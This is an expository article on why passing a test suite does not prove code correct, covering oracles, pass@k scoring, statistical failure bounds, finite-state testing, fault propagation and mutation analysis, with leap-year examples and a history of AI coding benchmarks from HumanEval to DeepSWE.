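# What Passing Tests Leave Unseen: The Limits of Test Suites and the Hardening of AI Coding Benchmarks

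## What it means for code to pass its tests

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Programmers test code to decide whether it is ready to use, and researchers use tests to measure how well AI systems write code. The researchers give a language model a programming task, run the program it writes against a collection of tests called a test suite, and count the task as solved if every test passes. A coding benchmark is a published set of tasks with their test suites.

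Passing a test suite is weaker evidence that a program is correct than it sounds, because the suite usually covers only a small part of the possible inputs. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases selected from a "usually infinite execution domain". A program can therefore pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody chose to test.

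### A function that passes three tests

Take a function that should report whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, which most of the world uses, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A programmer who remembers only the first part of the rule might write this in Python:

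```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder when `year` is divided by 4, so the function returns True if that remainder is zero. Suppose the programmer tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000.

| Year | Right answer | Function returns | In the suite? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False | yes | pass |
| 2024 | True | True | yes | pass |
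| 2000 | True | True | yes | pass |
| 1900 | False | True | no | would fail |

This is a reasonable suite. It tests an ordinary year, a leap year and a century year, and the test for 2000 would catch a programmer who remembered that centuries are special but forgot the rule about 400. But it misses the opposite mistake, which is to treat every century year as a leap year. How useful a test is depends on which error the programmer made, and the person choosing the tests rarely knows that beforehand.

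### Plausible and correct

A specification is a statement, formal or informal, of what a program should do on every permitted input. A program is correct if it meets its specification on all of those inputs, so the same code can be correct under one specification and wrong under another. The function above gives a wrong answer for only three years in every 400, and for none from 1901 to 2099. It is correct if the specification permits only the years in that range, but wrong if the specification also permits 1900, however rarely anyone enters that year.

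A program that passes its test suite is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. The term comes from research on automated program repair, in which software generates candidate fixes for a bug and keeps the ones that pass the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch (a proposed change to existing code) plausible if it produces correct outputs for all inputs in the validation suite. They needed the term because the repair systems they studied had reported many incorrect patches. Most of those patches were not plausible either, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation infrastructure. So even the claim that code passes its tests depends on the harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results.

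Plausibility depends on the test suite. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a patch can be plausible under a benchmark's own tests and fail a broader set. The leap-year function stops being plausible if 1900 is added to its suite, even though the function hasn't changed.

Every test also needs what testers call an oracle, a way of telling a right output from a wrong one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and they note that without an automated oracle a person has to do it. In the leap-year suite the oracle is three assertions, lines of test code that compare the function's output with an answer the programmer wrote down. Wu and colleagues list other oracles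 used in program repair, including a reference implementation (a second program whose output serves as the right answer) and a human reviewer's judgment. They also point out that more test executions sample more behaviour but do not by themselves verify that the expected outcomes are right.

The classic statement of what tests can establish comes from *Notes on Structured Programming* by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970): "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." Dijkstra dated the text August 1969, and the second edition followed in April 1970. He presents the remark as a corollary of his argument that nobody could try every input of even a single multiplication circuit.

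Taken literally, the remark is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. For example, a leap-year function specified for the years 1583 to 9999 has 8,417 inputs, and a computer can run through them in well under a second. But someone still has to supply 8,417 right answers. In practice they would come from another program that the tester trusts, so the proof would depend on that program being correct.

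The first half of the remark also needs a qualification. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but it shows a bug in the program only if the expected answer was right and the specification required it.

### Two ways to misjudge a program

A test suite can therefore pass a wrong program, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. The leap-year function is an example of false acceptance. For an example of false rejection, suppose the specification applies the Gregorian rule to every year, and a tester adds a test for the year 1500 after looking it up in a history book. Europe used the Julian calendar in 1500, and in that calendar every fourth year was a leap year without exception, so the tester records True as the expected answer. The Gregorian rule gives False, so a function that follows the specification fails the test.

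| | Passes the suite | Fails the suite |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | Right verdict: the full Gregorian rule, tested on 2023, 2024 and 2000 | False rejection: the full Gregorian rule, tested on 1500 with True as the expected answer |
| **Wrong program** | False acceptance: "divisible by 4", tested on 2023, 2024 and 2000 | Right verdict: "divisible by 4", tested on 1900 |

If the specification had said only "report whether the year was a leap year", neither answer for 1500 would be clearly right. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe such vagueness as a common weakness of coding benchmarks. A task description may leave out which inputs to expect or how to handle exceptions, and a capable model then looks incapable if its assumptions differ from those in the tests.

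Many sources call a false acceptance a false positive and a false rejection a false negative, but those terms are ambiguous because they depend on what counts as a positive. In patch grading a positive is a pass, while in bug finding it is an alarm. Liu and colleagues use "false-positives" in the second sense, for spurious differences caused by giving a program invalid inputs. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

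### From tests to a benchmark score

The modern way of scoring AI-written code dates largely from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark HumanEval along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. A HumanEval task gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the harness runs the result against unit tests, which are small tests of a single piece of code. The paper reports an average of 7.7 tests per task, while Liu and colleagues report 9.6.

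Earlier evaluations often compared the model's text with a reference solution, the accepted answer supplied with the task. This works badly for code because two correct programs can look very different. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than programs that behaved exactly as the reference did. They proposed measuring "functional correctness" instead, counting a sample as correct if it passes the unit tests. Running the code was an improvement on comparing text, but in the vocabulary above, it measures plausibility.

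Later benchmarks apply the same idea to whole code bases. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the model receives an existing code base and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, and must produce a patch that resolves the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution, or gold patch, is in place, so they check for the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. Passing the first group shows only that the edit behaves acceptably on the inputs in those tests, although OpenAI writes that "this means the edit solves the issue".

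The model does not see the tests. A task in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026), a more recent benchmark, has the usual parts: an instruction file read by the agent (a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps), a description of the computing environment, a folder of held-out tests and a reference solution. Withholding the tests matters because code can fit a known suite without solving the problem. For example, a function that returns True for 2000 and 2024 and False for every other year would pass all three leap-year tests.

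Scoring is usually all or nothing. A SWE-bench task has about 120 tests on average, and a patch that fails one of them gets the same score as a patch that fails them all. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Partial credit can mislead badly. In the leap-year task, a function that returns False for every year is useless, yet it gives the right answer for 303 years in every 400, so it would score about 76% on a large suite of randomly chosen years. APPS, an earlier benchmark of coding problems, reported the share of tests passed alongside the strict score, but Chen and colleagues avoided using that share.

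Language models add a complication, because they usually generate text with some randomness, and the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. The direct way to estimate it is to draw *k* samples for each task and see whether any passes, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number *n* of samples per task (200 in their experiments, with *k* up to 100), counted the number *c* that passed, and computed

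$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* samples that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of *k* contains no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. With 10 samples, 3 of them passing, and *k* = 5, there are 252 groups and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of samples that pass.

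Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate of pass@*k*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the share of passing samples, is biased, meaning that it misses the true value even on average over many repetitions. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing on each attempt, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher draws only two samples. Neither sample passes a quarter of the time, one passes half of the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The simpler estimate is 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, for an average of 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average equal to the true value of 0.75.

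The choice of *k* changes the meaning of a score as well as its size. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100. Achieving the higher score in practice requires a way to pick the passing sample out of the hundred, and Chen and colleagues observe that a programmer using an autocomplete tool has no unit tests for doing so. The abstract of *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) accordingly gives results as pass@1. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also uses pass@1 in its chart for DeepSWE. Each system attempts the full set of tasks four times, and its score is the share of scored attempts that pass.

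No choice of *k* removes the two kinds of error, because *c* counts the programs that pass, whether or not they are correct. If a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones, a model that writes 50 correct programs out of 100 scores 45 + 5 = 50, which is the right score even though ten of the individual verdicts are wrong. A weak model with 10 correct programs scores 9 + 9 = 18, nearly double its true score, while a strong one with 90 scores only 81 + 1 = 82. The same tests overstate the weak model's score and understate the strong one's, so false rejections matter more as models improve.

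Benchmark makers have repaired or replaced their suites because of these errors and because of contamination (a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions). OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but by February 2026 it was recommending SWE-Bench Pro instead, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The main benchmarks in this succession are as follows.

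| Date | Benchmark | What it contains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | HumanEval | 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests | Chen and colleagues |
| May 2023 | HumanEval+ | The same 164 problems with about 80 times as many tests | Liu and colleagues |
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python code bases | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers screened | OpenAI |
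| September 2025 | SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 longer tasks from 41 code bases, some of them not public | Deng and Da |
| May 2026 | DeepSWE | 113 newly written tasks in five programming languages | Datacurve |

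## Why a finite set of tests cannot establish correctness

Longer test suites catch more wrong programs, which is why benchmark makers keep adding tests. But no finite suite catches every wrong program unless it includes every permitted input. To see why, consider a program that simply stores the answers to the three leap-year tests:

```python
stored = {2023: False, 2024: True, 2000: True}

def is_leap(year):
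    return stored.get(year, False)
```

The function returns False for any year that isn't in the table, so it gets 2028 wrong. If the tester adds 2028 to the suite, one more entry in the table makes the program pass again. The same change works for a suite of any size, so for every suite that leaves out even one permitted input, there is a wrong program that passes it.

People rarely write programs like this by accident, but tests alone cannot rule them out. To conclude that a program is correct, a tester needs some further knowledge about it. In other branches of engineering, that knowledge often comes from physics. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Marcel Böhme, 2018) recounts a comparison by the computer scientist John Rushby. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave. Software has no such continuity, so a correct answer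 for 1899 is no reason to expect one for 1900.

### Ideal test sets

The stored-answers argument builds a program to defeat a given suite, whereas a tester starts with a program and looks for tests that would expose its faults. Anderson (2000), in lecture slides on testing, calls a test set ideal for a program if the program, whenever it is incorrect, fails at least one of the tests. A program that passes an ideal test set is therefore correct. Every program has an ideal test set with only one test. If the program is incorrect, the test can be any input on which it fails, and if it is correct, any test will do. For the function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, the single year 1900 is an ideal test set, but the tester has to know where the function fails to choose it.

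In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) studied the rules used to choose tests. A rule is reliable if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. A rule is valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one test set that satisfies the rule exposes the error. They proved that if a rule has both properties, a program that passes one test set satisfying it is correct. If the program were wrong, it would fail some test set satisfying the rule because the rule is valid, and it would then fail all of them because the rule is reliable, including the one it passed.

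Here is how three rules fare with the "divisible by 4" function:

| Rule for choosing the tests | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Any three years from 1901 to 2099 | Yes, every set passes | No, no set exposes the error |
| Any three years | No, some sets pass and some fail | Yes, some sets include 1900 |
| Any three years, including a century year not divisible by 400 | Yes, every set fails | Yes |

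Reliability is of little use on its own, because a rule that never selects a revealing test is reliable. The third rule has both properties, but only for this error. A function that wrongly treats 2000 as an ordinary year would pass some of the sets the third rule allows and fail others. Simple general rules don't solve the problem either. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement in a program, or even every path through it, is not usually enough to make the tests reliable.

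In 1976 William Howden proved that no general procedure can produce a finite ideal test set (he called it "reliable") for every program. One way to see this is through Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Suppose a procedure could take any program and its specification and return a finite ideal test set. For any program *M*, we can write a second program that takes a whole number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification is "always return 0", the second program is correct exactly when *M* never stops. The procedure would supply a finite list of values of *n*, and running the second program on them would settle whether *M* ever stops. Turing showed that no procedure can settle this for every *M*, so the supposed procedure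 cannot exist. A tester may still find conclusive tests for a particular program.

### Too many inputs to try

The halting argument applies only to programs that accept infinitely many inputs. A function that takes a fixed number of bits has finitely many, and testing them all is practical when the input is one 32-bit integer. It has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion, which take just over four seconds to test at a billion tests a second.

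A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A million machines running in parallel could finish in about five hours, but if the function took a third 32-bit integer, they would need about 2.5 million years. Most useful functions take text, lists or files, which have far more possible values than three integers do.

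### The zero-failure bound

A tester who can't try every input can still estimate how often the program fails. Suppose the program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and the tester draws *n* inputs independently and at random from the same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this model for programs that run repeatedly in response to new inputs.

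If all *n* tests pass, a high failure rate becomes hard to believe. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is good once *n* reaches a hundred or so. After 1,000 passes the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of such 1,000-test runs would have turned up a failure. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on how good the program was likely to be before testing. The bound never reaches zero, however large *n* gets.

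The "divisible by 4" function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so *p* is 0.0075 if the tester draws years evenly from the 400-year cycle.

| Random years tested | Chance that this function passes them all | Upper bound on *p* after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 26% |
| 100 | 47% | 3% |
| 400 | 5% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Ten random tests miss the bug about 93% of the time, and a tester needs about 400 to have a 95% chance of catching it. A HumanEval task also has roughly ten tests. Even if those tests were random, passing them would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

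Testers usually do better than random testing because they choose their tests. A tester who knows the full Gregorian rule will think to try 1900 and catch the bug with that one test. But the formula applies only to random tests, so passing a suite of well-chosen tests doesn't give a comparable figure for the failure rate.

### When the tests differ from real use

The bound also depends on drawing the tests from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the program receives in use. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 years at random from 1950 to 2050. The "divisible by 4" function passes every test, and the formula gives a bound of 0.3%. That bound is safe for an appointment calendar. But on a family-history website where 2% of the queries concern the year 1900, the function fails 2% of the time, nearly seven times the bound.

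Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about software in general. A program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and they note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. At the time, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

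Benchmark suites are even further from a random sample. If the 120 or so tests of a typical SWE-bench task were independent draws from real use, passing them would put an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate. But developers wrote those tests to check particular features or to guard against bugs they had already encountered, and many exercise the same code in slightly different ways. The 2.5% bound is therefore not justified, and the true failure rate could be much higher or lower.

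A clean run is also evidence only about the version that was tested. If a test fails and a programmer fixes the fault, the fix may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in the fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

### Very low failure rates

For some software, even perfectly representative testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Large fleets can justify such a strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a rate of one catastrophic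 failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing bugs during testing shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar slowdown in testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability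 less.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which brings back the original problem of establishing a very low failure rate by testing.

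Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should believe after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer who begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can expect more, but those reasons have to be very strong. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, after only 1,000 hours of testing, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. The developers' track record doesn't justify that much confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and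 the observer knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success on the next is 11/12, or about 92%.

These limits are much less severe when tests run quickly. A function that takes a microsecond can be tested on a billion random inputs in about 17 minutes, and if it passes them all, the bound on its failure rate is three per billion calls. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made very long test runs feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the harness and the oracle are trustworthy. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. In their view, how much testing can show depends on the particular system and the evidence people can collect about it.

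### Estimating how much is still unseen

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of tests and the fact that they all passed. Testers can also record what the program did on each input and track how often it still does something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method for this from ecology. If an ecologist catches a thousand insects and many of the species turn up only once, there are probably many more species to find. Böhme applies the same reasoning to fuzzers, tools that automatically generate large numbers of test inputs. An input's "species" can be, for example, the path it takes through the program.

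Let *f*₁ be the number of species seen exactly once in *n* inputs. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is *f*₁/*n*. Suppose each path through the program counts as a species, and 1,000 random inputs follow eight paths, with 620, 240, 90, 41, 5, 2, 1 and 1 inputs on them. Two paths have appeared only once, so the chance that the next input follows a new path is about 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

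Böhme turns this into an estimate of risk by treating inputs that cause an error as species of their own. If no error has appeared, any error would be a new species, but so would other discoveries, so *f*₁/*n* serves as an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input causes an error. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

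This is a rather loose bound on crashes. If the 63.6 million inputs had been independent random draws, the 3/*n* formula would have given a figure about 150 times lower. The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows how quickly the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour. Böhme calculates that after 12 hours of fuzzing, AFL would need about a minute and a half to find its next new path, and after 24 hours, about 15 minutes.

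The estimate can also be far too low. The "divisible by 4" function has only one path, so after ten random years that all pass, there is one species with ten members and *f*₁ is zero. This makes the estimated risk zero too, although the function is wrong for 0.75% of years. The estimate also covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the errors its checks can detect. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the checks covered crashes and memory errors, so an image with the wrong colours would have passed.

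Many fuzzers, including AFL, keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for a fixed source of inputs substantially underestimate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the intended level.

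The estimate can also be too high when the species are blocks of code, because one input can run hundreds of new blocks at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program, and the number of blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimated probability is then 1,021/100, or more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run a block seen only once. The example has three such inputs, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

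Böhme also answers the objection that software lacks continuity. These statistical methods don't require similar inputs to give similar results, only that the tests sample the program's behaviour in a stable way. This is a fair reply for estimating how often a program fails, but even an accurate estimate doesn't show that the program never fails.

### When finite tests are conclusive

The stored-answers program can pass any incomplete suite and still be wrong because the tests are the only constraint on it. But if the tester already knows that the program being tested belongs to some restricted family, a finite number of tests can prove it correct.

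A finite set of tests can establish correctness if the program is known to compute a polynomial of limited degree. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, because their difference also has degree at most *d* and so has at most *d* roots. Testing *d* + 1 different points is therefore enough to tell one such polynomial from all others of degree at most *d*. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which has degree 2. If a program is known to compute a polynomial of degree at most 2, and it gives the right answers 0, 1 and 3 for *n* = 0, 1 and 2, then it is correct for every *n*.

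The conclusion holds only because the degree is limited. The cubic *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) passes the same three tests but returns 12 instead of 6 for *n* = 3. Even the right formula can stop behaving like a polynomial when a computer runs it. In Java, a standard integer has 32 bits, and `n * (n + 1) / 2` gives a negative answer for *n* = 46,341 because the product is too large to fit, although the correct sum would fit.

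Finite-state machines are a more practical case. They have a fixed number of internal states, and each input moves the machine from one state to another and may produce an output. A turnstile, for example, has the states "locked" and "unlocked" and the inputs "coin" and "push". Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, notes that the general problem of choosing valid and reliable tests has no solution, and so considers only control structures that can be modeled as finite-state machines.

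Finite testing is possible when the number of states is limited, because if two machines with *m* and *n* states behave differently, some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 1 inputs will expose the difference. If the turnstile and its specification have two states each, trying all eight sequences of three inputs is enough. Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical for larger machines, but Chow's method gives a much smaller suite. Its tests bring the machine to each state, try each input there, and then apply more inputs to identify the state the machine has moved to. If the program might have more states than the specification, the tester inserts extra inputs before that last step.

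The result is conclusive only if the program has no more states than the tester allowed for. A turnstile that jams after its thousandth coin must have a hidden counter, so it has far more than two states. With two possible inputs, each extra state the tester allows for roughly doubles the number of tests, so allowing for ten requires about a thousand times as many.

Assumptions like these are credible when the tester can check them without relying on the tests. A tester can read a three-line function that only adds and multiplies and work out its highest possible degree. If a tool generates a controller from a table of states, and the controller has no other memory, its developers can count the states. The assumptions are much less credible for a patch to a large code base, which SWE-bench calls for. Such code often reads files and databases or keeps results for later use, and a single 32-bit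 counter can give it more than four billion states.

For ordinary code, testers often make the weaker assumption that a competent programmer wrote the program and that any faults are small departures from a correct version. Mutation analysis, which checks whether a test suite detects small deliberate faults, builds on this assumption. The assumption excludes the stored-answers program but not the "divisible by 4" function, which is incorrect only because it omits one rule.

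## How wrong code can run under test without being caught

A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. Every test of the "divisible by 4" function runs its one faulty line, and the function gives the right answer for nearly every year anyway. A test exposes a fault only if four conditions hold:

1. The test runs the faulty code (reachability).
2. The faulty code puts the program in a wrong state, for example by giving a variable the wrong value (infection).
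3. The wrong state leads to a wrong output (propagation).
4. The oracle checks the part of the output that is wrong (revealability).

*Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (Voas and Miller, around 1992) gives reachability, infection and propagation as the necessary and sufficient conditions for a program to fail, and traces the idea to earlier work. But an automated test often checks only part of a program's output, so it can pass even when the output is wrong. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (Li and Offutt, 2017) adds revealability to these conditions.

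### One fault and five tests

The function below should return the week of the year for a given date, counting 1 to 7 January as week 1, 8 to 14 January as week 2, and so on. It contains a common leap-year mistake.

```python
BEFORE = [0, 31, 59, 90, 120, 151, 181, 212, 243, 273, 304, 334]

def week_of_year(year, month, day):
    n = BEFORE[month - 1] + day     # day number in an ordinary year
    if month > 2:
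        if year % 4 == 0:           # fault: ignores the century rule
            n = n + 1
    return (n - 1) // 7 + 1
```

The list `BEFORE` holds the number of days before each month, and `//` divides and rounds down. Four of the following tests pass, each for a different reason.

| Test | What happens | Missing condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `week_of_year(1900, 1, 15) == 3` | The date is in January, so the faulty line doesn't run | Reachability | pass |
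| `week_of_year(2023, 3, 15) == 11` | The faulty line runs, but 2023 is an ordinary year under either rule | Infection | pass |
| `week_of_year(1900, 3, 15) == 11` | `n` is 75 instead of 74, but both days are in week 11 | Propagation | pass |
| `1 <= week_of_year(1900, 3, 18) <= 53` | The function returns 12 instead of 11, but the test checks only the range | Revealability | pass |
| `week_of_year(1900, 3, 18) == 11` | The function returns 12 | None | fail |

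A date drawn at random from the 400-year cycle has about an 84% chance of reaching the fault. If it does, the fault has a 0.75% chance of infecting the state, and a wrong day number then has about a 14% chance of changing the week. Multiplying these gives about 0.09%, or 132 dates out of 146,097. Even with a perfect oracle, a tester would need about 3,300 random dates to have a 95% chance of catching the bug.

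### Estimating the chance that a fault shows

In this example we know where the fault is. *PIE* (propagation, infection and execution; Voas, 1992) presents a way to estimate the same three probabilities for any part of a program, without knowing whether it contains a fault.

In the procedure Voas and Miller describe, a tool estimates execution by running the program on random inputs and recording how many of them reach a given location. It estimates infection by making a small change to the code at that location and counting how often the program's state differs afterwards. If the state differs in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. It estimates propagation by pausing the program just after the location, putting a random value into a variable, and resuming the program. If the output changes in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate is 0.3.

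Errors tend to disappear where a program turns many possible inputs into few possible outputs. The week function, for example, reduces up to 366 day numbers to 53 weeks. Voas and Miller therefore advise designers to make such code return more of its internal state, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the usual advice to hide a module's internals. If `week_of_year` also returned `n`, a test that checked `n` for any date from March to December 1900 would expose the fault.

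Estimates of how often errors disappear in real programs vary widely. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020) lists earlier studies with rates from 7.4%, for 19 faults planted in Java programs, to 78%, for 12 real faults in C programs. The studies did not all measure the same thing, and several used very few faults, so they do not support a typical rate.

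### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Line coverage counts lines, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, such as the two ways an `if` can go. Both measure only what the tests reach. As Wu and colleagues point out, a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour that statement affects.

The "divisible by 4" function has one line in its body, so a single test gives 100% line coverage. To see its branches, we can write it out in full:

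```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

The test for 2024 takes one branch and the test for 2023 takes the other. The original three-test suite therefore has 100% line and branch coverage, yet it misses the bug. The bug is a missing rule, so there is no line for a coverage tool to mark as untested. Coverage would stay at 100% even if someone deleted every assertion and left only the function calls.

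Measuring coverage on a correct version can be more useful:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

None of the three tests runs the line `return False`, so a coverage report would show that the tests need a year like 1900. Benchmark makers can run such a report because they have a reference solution. But if the programmer wrote the same rule as a single expression on one line, line coverage is 100% again.

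### Mutation analysis

Mutation analysis, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978, checks whether a test suite fails when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a negated condition, and runs the test suite on each one. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the tester may need another test.

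Here are three mutants of the "divisible by 4" function, run on the original suite:

| Version | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `year % 4 == 0` | False | True | True | passes |
| Mutant 1: `year % 4 != 0` | True | False | False | killed |
| Mutant 2: `year % 2 == 0` | False | True | True | survives, but a test for 2022 would kill it |
| Mutant 3: `year % 4 <= 0` | False | True | True | survives every possible test |

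The `<=` mutant survives because the remainder is never negative, so the mutant always gives the same answer as the original. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. Here the suite kills one of two, so the score is 50%. Adding a test for 2022 raises it to 100%.

The suite now has a perfect mutation score on these mutants, and the function still gets 1900 wrong. Small changes to a condition about divisibility by 4 don't lead to a test of the century rule. The result is different if the tool starts from a correct function:

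```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

One possible mutant replaces the part in brackets with `True`, which leaves the "divisible by 4" function. It survives the tests for 2023, 2024, 2000 and 2022, and the tester has to add a year like 1900 to kill it.

To kill a mutant, a test must normally meet all four conditions, with the deliberate change in place of the fault. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) distinguishes this "strong" killing from "weak" killing, in which the change affects the program's state but need not affect its output. Suppose a tool removes the century rule from a correct `week_of_year`. A test on 15 March 1900 kills that mutant weakly, because `n` changes, but not strongly, because the week stays the same.

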